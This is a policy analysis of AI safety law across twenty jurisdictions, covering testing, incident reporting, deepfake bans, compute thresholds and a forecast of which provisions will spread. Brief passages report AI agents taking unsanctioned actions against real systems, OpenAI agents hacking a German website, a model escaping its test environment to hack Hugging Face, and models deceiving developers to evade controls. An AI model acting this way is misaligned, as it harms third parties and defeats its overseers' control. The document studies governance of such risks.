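### Many provisions, few of them binding

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen by another count in the same paper. Both figures are generous because they include bills that haven't become law. Chile qualifies through a single bill that it hasn't passed, and part of Kenya's coverage comes from a bill that a Senate committee rejected in October 2026.

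Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 26 | The AI Act, as amended |
| Brazil | 18 | Criminal law and rules for courts and elections |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Online Safety Act 2023, Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
| South Korea | 8 | AI Framework Act and its decree |
| Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, India and a Dubai financial free zone | 21 together | Mostly laws on particular sectors |

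The EU and Brazil together hold more than half of the binding provisions. Brazil hasn't passed its general AI bill, so its 18 provisions come from separate bodies of law that legislators and judicial authorities extended to AI. None of the UK's 12 provisions imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. They include France and Germany, where the AI Act applies directly, so people there have legal protection that this count leaves out. The UAE also seems to be among the ten, because its only binding provisions come from the Dubai free zone.

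### Risk assessment

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on assessing systemic risk. Of these provisions, 46 percent give the duty to a public authority, and a third of those are from the UK. None of them requires the authority to assess a model before its release. Most create risk registers, coordination centres or monitoring mandates, which may help a government understand the market but impose no duties on developers.

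Only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have binding AI safety rules, and only the EU's and South Korea's apply to the companies that build models. Australia's rule covers suppliers of internet services. Brazil's rules cover courts that adopt AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require assessors to send their results to a named authority, and 65 percent expressly don't. This hardly matters when the assessor is itself an authority. But a company could find that its model helps people make a biological weapon, record this only in an internal file and still comply with most of the guidance in the sample.

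Most provisions don't mention catastrophic risks. Eleven refer to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and eleven to loss of control over AI, compared with 21 on fundamental rights. South Korea's Act mentions neither of those risks. The EU's most detailed list of such risks is in its voluntary Code of Practice, and the AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

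### Testing

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verification across sixteen jurisdictions. Six are binding. Two of these only set up evaluation bodies, a third lets the EU's AI Office assess certain systems before they go on sale, and a fourth requires audits of the AI that Brazilian courts use. The other two are the AI Act's duty on providers to test the most capable models and Article 30 of South Korea's Act. Schwab and colleagues list the Korean article as binding on developers in their analysis, but write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, so Korea is at best a borderline case.

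Self-assessment is the default, allowed or required by 90 of the 136 provisions. Only 30 allow an independent tester, often because older regulations already used one. For example, the UAE's central bank tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as they might for any other supplier.

Most of the provisions also lack a benchmark or a condition for failure, though they name sixteen kinds of check, from audits to red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). A developer that tests its own model can therefore choose the test, the standard and when to stop. Only two texts call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This is probably the most relevant test for weapons risks, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger.

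### Bans on conduct and bans on capabilities

The mapping contains 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build a database. Only 24 forbid a capability, meaning the system must not be able to do something, no matter who uses it. For example, an assessment framework in New South Wales limits AI that can copy itself. The other 13 forbid a harmful result.

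About half of the bans on use are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. This matters because an authority can test a model for a banned capability before release, but can usually punish a banned use only after it happens.

The campaign for AI "red lines" is mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities, but national law gives it few precedents. The sample has one prohibition concerning weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive hacking. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from non-binding Emirati ethics guidance. The sample excludes defence and national security law, which may contain other bans. Prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety law already forbade similar conduct, so legislators only had to add AI to an existing offence.

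Some of the strictest bans are the hardest to enforce. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 include no method of detecting a breach. Conditional bans are easier to enforce because they tend to belong to regulatory regimes that already have inspectors.

### Borrowed channels for incident reports

Serious incident reporting is the rarest of the four. The researchers found 27 provisions and 78 confirmed absences, and ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

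Only three provisions in the sample have both a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Two are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. The table compares some of the better developed duties.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Set by severity | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
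| Brazilian judicial resolution | Courts | Harmful event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective orders |
| Indian rules for online intermediaries | Platforms | Content involving an offence that another law says they must report | None | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
| South Korean financial guidelines | Financial companies | AI incident that could threaten the financial system | "Immediately" | None |

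India, Israel and South Korea mostly route AI reports through older systems for cyberattacks, money laundering or financial failures. This is quick to set up because companies already know the regulator and the form. But the older systems' conditions for reporting still apply. If a model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice without a personal data leak, a service failure or a suspicious payment, these systems might not require a report.

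A government can adapt an existing reporting rule by changing which events require a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial bodies to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of deepfakes or generative AI. India's cybersecurity agency added AI-assisted attacks to the events that companies must report within six hours.

Outside the EU, no model provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents. No jurisdiction, including the EU, has assigned a body to combine reports from different companies, so every regulator could miss a fault that appears mildly in five models.

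### Sexual deepfakes: a ban that spread quickly

Many countries have made it a crime to share fake sexual images of real people without their consent. The dates below show how quickly these laws spread.

| Date | Where | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | United Kingdom | Online Safety Act bans sharing intimate images, including digitally altered ones |
| May 2024 | EU | Directive tells member states to criminalise the sharing of intimate or manipulated material |
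| August 2024 | Peru | Decree extends an existing offence to images that people make or alter digitally |
| September 2024 | South Korea | Possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes become crimes; maximum sentence rises to seven years |
| October 2024 | IPU | Resolution asks parliaments to act |
| May 2025 | United States | Take It Down Act covers AI-made images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them |
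| June 2026 | IPU | Guide for parliaments |
| December 2026 | EU | Ban on "nudifier" systems starts to apply |

Peru's case shows why such a ban can spread quickly. *Decreto Legislativo Nº 1625* (El Peruano, 2024) amended an existing offence in the criminal code. The amended article sets a prison term of two to five years for spreading or selling sexual images of a person without permission, including images "made or modified by digital or technological means". The sentence is longer if the offender is a current or former partner, or if the victim is a child. The decree also created an offence of using such images for sexual blackmail. Congress had given the government power to legislate on crime and other subjects for 90 days, so the change needed no separate bill, and the government didn't have to assess its regulatory impact.

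Eight months later, Peru went further with *Ley 32314* (Congreso de la República, 2025), which names deepfakes in the offences of child pornography and defamation and makes using AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general. Neither text puts a duty on AI companies. The 2024 article covers spreading images but not making them. Meneses Ochoa (2026), writing in the Peruvian judiciary's journal, questions whether its wording adequately covers realistic synthetic content.

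The UK began with the same omission, as the Online Safety Act bans sharing fake explicit images but not creating them (UN News, *When justice fails*, 2026). Parliament made creating them an offence in 2025, in the Data (Use and Access) Act. Baroness Charlotte Owen, who led work on the subject in the House of Lords, later gave an interview to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026), which makes her experience available to legislators in other countries.

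The Inter-Parliamentary Union's June guide, *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), recommends an offence that covers creating, possessing, sharing, selling and threatening to share such images, whether real or synthetic. It lists laws from around the world and encourages parliaments to exchange model legislation. The guide is much more usable than the 2024 resolution, but it came after most of the laws in the table. The resolution came after the EU directive, the Peruvian decree and the Korean amendment, so it can't have caused them.

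Domestic scandals better explain the timing of laws against sexual deepfakes. South Korea acted within weeks of the discovery of Telegram channels that shared fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers. In Mexico, women who had suffered digital abuse campaigned for the 2021 federal law that legislators extended to AI images in 2024. Lena Gumnior, a German legislator who has proposed a similar law, told the Inter-Parliamentary Union that "public scandals are oftentimes the drivers of necessary change".

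The people restricted by a ban on fake nudes also can't easily lobby against it. Energy taxes spread slowly because steelmakers fought them, but makers of fake nudes have no trade association. A criminal offence also needs no new regulator or technical standard. Enforcement is harder, since only 4 percent of people who contact Britain's helpline for victims also go to the police.

Rules that reach AI companies have spread less. Stanford HAI records that in February 2025 the UK announced plans to criminalise AI tools for generating sexual images of children and said it would be the first country to do so. The EU's nudifier ban is broader, and its rule against selling systems without adequate safeguards comes close to banning a capability. The IPU's guide argues that duties on AI companies are more likely to bring systemic change than offences aimed only at users.

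### Compute thresholds: a rule that barely spread

Compute thresholds are measured by the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. A developer using 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in about 12 days, and the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in South Korea and California in about 116 days.

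| | Operations | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| South Korea | 10<sup>26</sup> | The model must also be state of the art and pass a test of severity | Manage risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry |
| California | 10<sup>26</sup> | High revenue, for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents |

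The same amount of training compute can therefore have different legal consequences. Suppose a small company, a year behind the leading developers, trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company would have to prove otherwise. South Korea would probably not cover it, because the model isn't state of the art. California would class it as a frontier model but wouldn't require a safety framework from a company with little revenue.

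Among the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold to decide which models are subject to duties. Seventeen define general-purpose AI or something similar, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or the type of content the model produces. A threshold is easier to apply than a description because a developer knows roughly how much computation it used, but it is only useful if it triggers duties and an authority can check the figure. Countries without a frontier developer may see little point in a threshold, because nearly all the models above it come from abroad.

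The EU's threshold is much harder to copy than the deepfake ban. Peru could ban deepfakes by adding a phrase to its criminal code and relying on its existing police and courts. To make the EU's threshold work, Peru would also need testing rules, technical staff and some power over companies in California.

### Safety institutes before safety duties

Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have an AI safety institute or another body that evaluates models. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, while the rest can measure and advise but can't order a developer to change a model. In July 2026 the UK's institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests. It could publish its findings, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

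Governments have practical reasons to set up an institute before passing binding rules. A ministry can often fund one without a new law, and companies seldom object to a body that can't fine them. Regulators also need to know which tests work before they can require them, and an institute can help them find out. Starting with an institute also suits governments that want AI investment. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the country's priority was commercialisation and did not expect a general AI law, even as Canada was enlarging its institute.

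Countries that set up ways to test AI may never make testing mandatory. Thirty of the 136 testing provisions assign testing to a national authority, and 23 create institutes, test programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to undergo a test. Singapore has published some of the most detailed testing methods in the sample, including tools for simulating attacks on a model, but no company has to use them.

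Institutes share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members can compare tests and agree on how to interpret the results, but joining doesn't give them power over developers. Canada has renamed its institute, using almost the same words as the network's name. Kenya is a member, although it hasn't yet set up the incident reporting channel that its national strategy promised. As Schwab and colleagues note, better-funded partners tend to set the agenda in such arrangements.

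A method can gain force if an authority with legal powers adopts it. The two texts that call for human uplift testing are the UK institute's 2024 description of its approach and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice. Companies can follow the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's drafters may have taken the idea from British evaluators, or both groups may have taken it from the same research.

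### Similar provisions do not prove influence

Schwab and colleagues' data can't show why provisions resemble one another, which the study didn't set out to explain. They recorded 36 texts that name another text in the sample, but these references cluster in the EU, the UK and Singapore, and most are guidance citing the law it explains. The references show how rules fit together within a legal system, not how one government learnt from another. Legislators can copy a foreign clause without saying so, and the researchers didn't study drafting papers.

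The interviews are in places better evidence than the mapping. One Chilean expert described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the AI Act, while the mapping shows only that both texts put duties on providers.

A country's AI rules can also influence another country that doesn't copy them. Switzerland has a single text in the sample and no binding rule, and the experts who reviewed its entry attributed this to the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the Act whatever the Swiss parliament does, so the parliament has less reason to pass a similar law. Counting similar provisions would therefore miss the EU's influence on Switzerland.

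## Which safety provisions are likely to spread next

Deepfake bans reached many countries within about three years, while compute thresholds barely spread. The history of privacy, environmental and AI law suggests reasons for this difference, which also support a rough forecast for other provisions. No study has tested the forecast, and someone else could reasonably score several provisions differently.

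### Five predictors

- Who bears the cost. Energy taxes spread slowly because organised industries had to pay them. A provision scores 2 if those who pay have little power to resist, 1 if the cost is small, and 0 if large companies would pay heavily or might have to withdraw a product.
- Whether an existing body can enforce the rule. Most of the authorities that Schwab and colleagues mapped are older than general-purpose AI. A provision scores 2 if police, courts or regulators could enforce it now, 1 if they could enforce part of it, and 0 if it needs a new body with technical staff.
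- Whether voters can see the harm. South Korea toughened its deepfake law within weeks of a scandal. A provision scores 2 if victims are already in the news, 1 if voters hear about the danger but wouldn't connect it with this rule, and 0 otherwise.
- Whether companies can comply in one market only. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that companies which already follow an EU rule worldwide may lobby other governments to adopt it. But they found only one EU regulation that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management. That is too little evidence for a score, so the table records the answer without counting it.
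- Whether copying earns a reward. Data protection had adequacy decisions, and no AI provision offers a country anything comparable. Every provision would score 0, so the table leaves this predictor out.

A total of 4 or more predicts wide spread, 2 or 3 predicts spread in a weakened form, and 0 or 1 predicts little spread. "Wide" means that by the end of 2030 at least ten of Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions have a binding version of the provision, counting France and Germany under EU law. "Weakened" means that at least ten have some version, but mostly as guidance, or without a deadline, a penalty or a duty on the developer. "Little" means anything less.

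| Provision | Cost | Enforcer | Visible harm | Total | Can companies comply in one market only? | Forecast | Most likely channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake bans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Wide | Parliamentary networks, after a scandal at home |
| Labelling of AI content | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Mostly | Wide | The EU's AI Act as a template |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Weakened | Networks of regulators, especially in cybersecurity and finance |
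| Liability for developers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Weakened | Party groups in the European Parliament |
| Risk assessment by providers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Mostly | Weakened | The Council of Europe's convention |
| Independent testing before release | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Little | Safety institutes |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Partly | Little | An agreement between governments that host developers |
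| Compute thresholds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Depends on the duties attached | Little | The EU or California, copied by countries that build large models |

Labelling only just qualifies as wide. Media and consumer regulators could enforce it, but Siegmann and Anderljung cite the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who warn that authorities will struggle to find undisclosed deepfakes. If regulators cannot find them, the enforcer score falls to 0 and labelling moves to the weakened group.

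Liability is relatively easy to enforce because every country has courts, but the companies that would pay are powerful. After the veto of California's S.B. 1047, American state bills moved from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June includes liability only as a bare principle, according to Khan's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's 1985 directive on defective products is a precedent for this weaker form of liability. Siegmann and Anderljung report that more than a dozen countries copied it, although it led to few significant court cases even in Europe. The most likely outcome is therefore that countries extend ordinary product liability to software, without special rules for AI developers.

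Risk assessment requirements can spread easily if companies write their own plans and nobody checks them. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers of advanced models to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement would give a foreign regulator a document to read but no way to check its accuracy.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting scores 1 point for cost because it costs companies little until something goes wrong. It also scores 1 for enforcement because cybersecurity and financial regulators already receive incident reports, but their rules cover only some of the harm AI can do.

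The third point concerns visible harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before the public found out in September. Voters heard about it, but they may not have concluded that a reporting law would have revealed it sooner.

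The total of 3 suggests that governments will add AI to existing reporting forms and that banks, hospitals and platforms will fill them in, while model developers mostly will not. Even lawmakers who copy rules enthusiastically change the details. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents the draft as raising leading state rules to national standards. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the American privacy think tank FPF, shows how the definitions changed. The draft doesn't require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident, which makes it stricter than the state laws in that respect. But it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, and it exempts developers with revenue of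 $50 million or less.

The forecast assumes that regulators elsewhere will keep their current conditions for reporting. If they required a report whenever an AI system causes serious harm, the enforcer score would rise to 2 and the total to 4, and the forecast would change to wide spread.

### Independent testing before release

Based on its total score of 1, few countries will require independent testing. It scores 0 for cost because a bad result could delay a company's main product, and 0 for enforcement because almost no national evaluation body has power over developers. It scores 1 for visible harm because the public has heard of models misbehaving in tests.

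This score applies if each country needs its own testers. But a test result for a model holds wherever the model is sold, so one good audit could serve every country. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If these auditors produce reports that other governments trust, a ministry in Nairobi or Santiago could make the report a condition of sale. The company would already have paid for the audit, so the cost score would rise to 1. Any procurement office or consumer regulator could ask for a copy, so the enforcer score would rise to 2. The total would then be 4, enough for the provision to spread widely.

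That assumption may not hold. The agreement behind the auditors is non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In September ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. Khan argues that audits and pre-release tests depend on methods that don't exist yet and on a capable regulator. The federal testing centre may not look independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A foreign government might reasonably hesitate to rely on the centre's approval, particularly during a trade dispute with Washington.

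*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would make such audits more credible. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If any of the three passed, foreign regulators could ask for something firmer than a voluntary audit.

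### How a 2022 forecast turned out

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released and two years before the AI Act became law. They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of it. They count any spread of rules from the EU as a Brussels effect, so their forecast could come true more easily than one based on Bradford's narrower idea of market power.

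Their model of company behaviour explains why they expected some duties to travel further than others. A company sells its EU version abroad if

R<sub>c</sub> − V<sub>c</sub> > R<sub>s</sub> − V<sub>s</sub> − F − D

- R<sub>c</sub> is the revenue outside Europe from the EU-compliant version, and V<sub>c</sub> is the compliance cost that grows with sales.
- R<sub>s</sub> and V<sub>s</sub> are the same amounts for a separate version that doesn't follow EU rules.
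- F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' rules.
- D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

Suppose a company could earn $100 million outside the EU from a separate version of its AI product, with no compliance costs. Selling the EU version there would earn $97 million, because it refuses some requests, and would cost $2 million in compliance. The company does better selling the EU version everywhere if maintaining two versions costs more than $5 million. Adding a notice to a European chatbot costs almost nothing, so the company would add the notice only in Europe. Training a different model from the start, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", costs far more.

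The table sets their main predictions against events up to December 2026.

| Prediction in 2022 | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators may add rules on general-purpose models to the Act | They did, and the duties began in August 2025 | Right |
| Other governments will adopt some EU-inspired AI rules | South Korea passed a law with a similar structure; Brazil, Chile and Kenya drafted closer copies but haven't passed them | Partly right |
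| The Act's high-risk requirements may become the global gold standard | The EU postponed them before they had applied | Wrong so far |
| Companies will apply some high-risk duties worldwide, for example on medical devices | The duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Companies that follow the Act worldwide will lobby for similar laws elsewhere | Amazon's cloud company criticised Canada's bill and praised South Korea's leniency | Wrong so far |
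| The EU will hardly use conditions or rewards to export the Act | Nothing like an adequacy decision exists for AI | Right |
| US law will not be stricter than the EU's, so American rules are unlikely to displace European ones | Congress has passed no law on advanced AI, but Washington has used tariffs and export controls | Right about the law, but it overlooked the pressure |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy the Act | China wrote its own rules on generative AI and labelling before the EU's took effect | Doubtful |

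The predictions based on the Act's design did fairly well, but those that assumed politicians and companies would behave as they had under the GDPR did badly. Siegmann and Anderljung counted the EU's regulatory capacity among its strengths, yet the EU was not ready to enforce the high-risk rules on time. They did foresee that Chinese regulators might move first on some subjects and that California might influence federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which builds on state rules, would support the second prediction if Congress passed it.

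Their record is a reason to trust the earlier table's scores for cost, enforcement and visibility more than the channel listed in its last column. Those scores depend largely on the provision itself, but the channel depends on which institutions keep their influence until 2030.

### AI changes faster than privacy or pollution did

A rule for AI models may be out of date before a second country copies it. Data protection laws had half a century to spread, and a sulphur limit from 1980 still makes sense because sulphur hasn't changed. Crum notes that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo doubts the AI Act's global impact partly because AI rules may go out of date so quickly. The SAFE AI Act has a similar weakness at home because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait.

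The objection affects some provisions much more than others. Compute thresholds and named tests become outdated quickly because they describe today's technology. A ban on fake sexual images describes what someone does to a victim, so it also covers future software. Faster technological change would therefore widen the gap between the provisions at the top and bottom of the table.

It may also favour rules that tell an authority to monitor AI development over rules that set limits. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One response is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct an existing federal centre to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of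 Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let a regulator require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow. By the first two predictors, monitoring is easier to pass and copy because it costs companies little and uses an existing office.

Getting a bill to a vote often takes longer than drafting it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, reports that the act's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn the core of the June draft into a bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Brazil's bill has been in that country's Congress since May 2023. If votes take this long, quick drafting will not shorten the forecast's timetable much.

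### A disaster could change the order

A large disaster would raise the provisions' scores for visible harm. If every provision scored 2 in that column, incident reporting, liability and risk assessment would each total 4 or more, which predicts wide spread. Compute thresholds would total 3 and the other two provisions at the bottom of the table would total 2, so all three would spread in weakened form. The provisions' ranking would change less than their totals, because a disaster wouldn't give countries trained inspectors.

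Events in 2026 evidently changed what legislators were willing to propose. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Trahan agreed to work on the June draft because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, after Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a guaranteed way to shut models down, which the newer state bills had dropped. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported the requirement. No federal law has resulted yet, and Irwin describes Congress as preoccupied with other business in early September.

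The size of the disaster would matter too. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk by harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports a similar threshold in a proposal from Anthropic, a company that the law would regulate. An accident that injured 20 people might frighten voters in several countries but still fall below a threshold their legislators had copied.

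Schwab and colleagues summarise Chatham House research concluding that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The deepfake laws fit this pattern, since scandals made them urgent and the criminal courts already existed. The need for existing institutions also makes safety institutes more valuable than the forecast implies, because in the week after an accident a government could give powers to an institute that has none today.

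### A decision in Washington or Beijing

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The government gave no specific details of its security concern (Reuters, 2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For those 18 days, one US ministry decided whether people in other countries could use the models, and no foreign parliament or regional organisation had a say.

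This is the most serious objection to the forecast, at least for provisions that concern the model itself. The order showed how little other countries' rules on testing or capabilities may matter, though it did not spread a rule to them. An American law would have a more lasting effect. If Congress required approval before release, the same tested model would go on sale everywhere. Foreign legislators might then see less need for a testing law of their own, and independent testing would spread little, as forecast. But they might instead copy the American law, since they could then use the same auditors, and the forecast would be wrong.

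A weaker American law might be easier to copy. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a Senate debate over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In Weyland's terms this is a principle, so it could fit many legal systems.

None of the federal proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's revised bill. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote but doesn't guarantee the president's signature.

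The effect of Chinese decisions is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Beijing would struggle to change what companies sell abroad, because many companies already make separate products for the Chinese market. They saw some chance that governments with similar political aims would copy Chinese rules, and that Chinese firms would spread their practices through exports. Crum adds that the success of DeepSeek's model seems to have reduced China's interest in working with others on regulation. Deepfake bans and labelling rules would probably survive whatever either power decides, because national police and regulators can enforce them against people and platforms at home.
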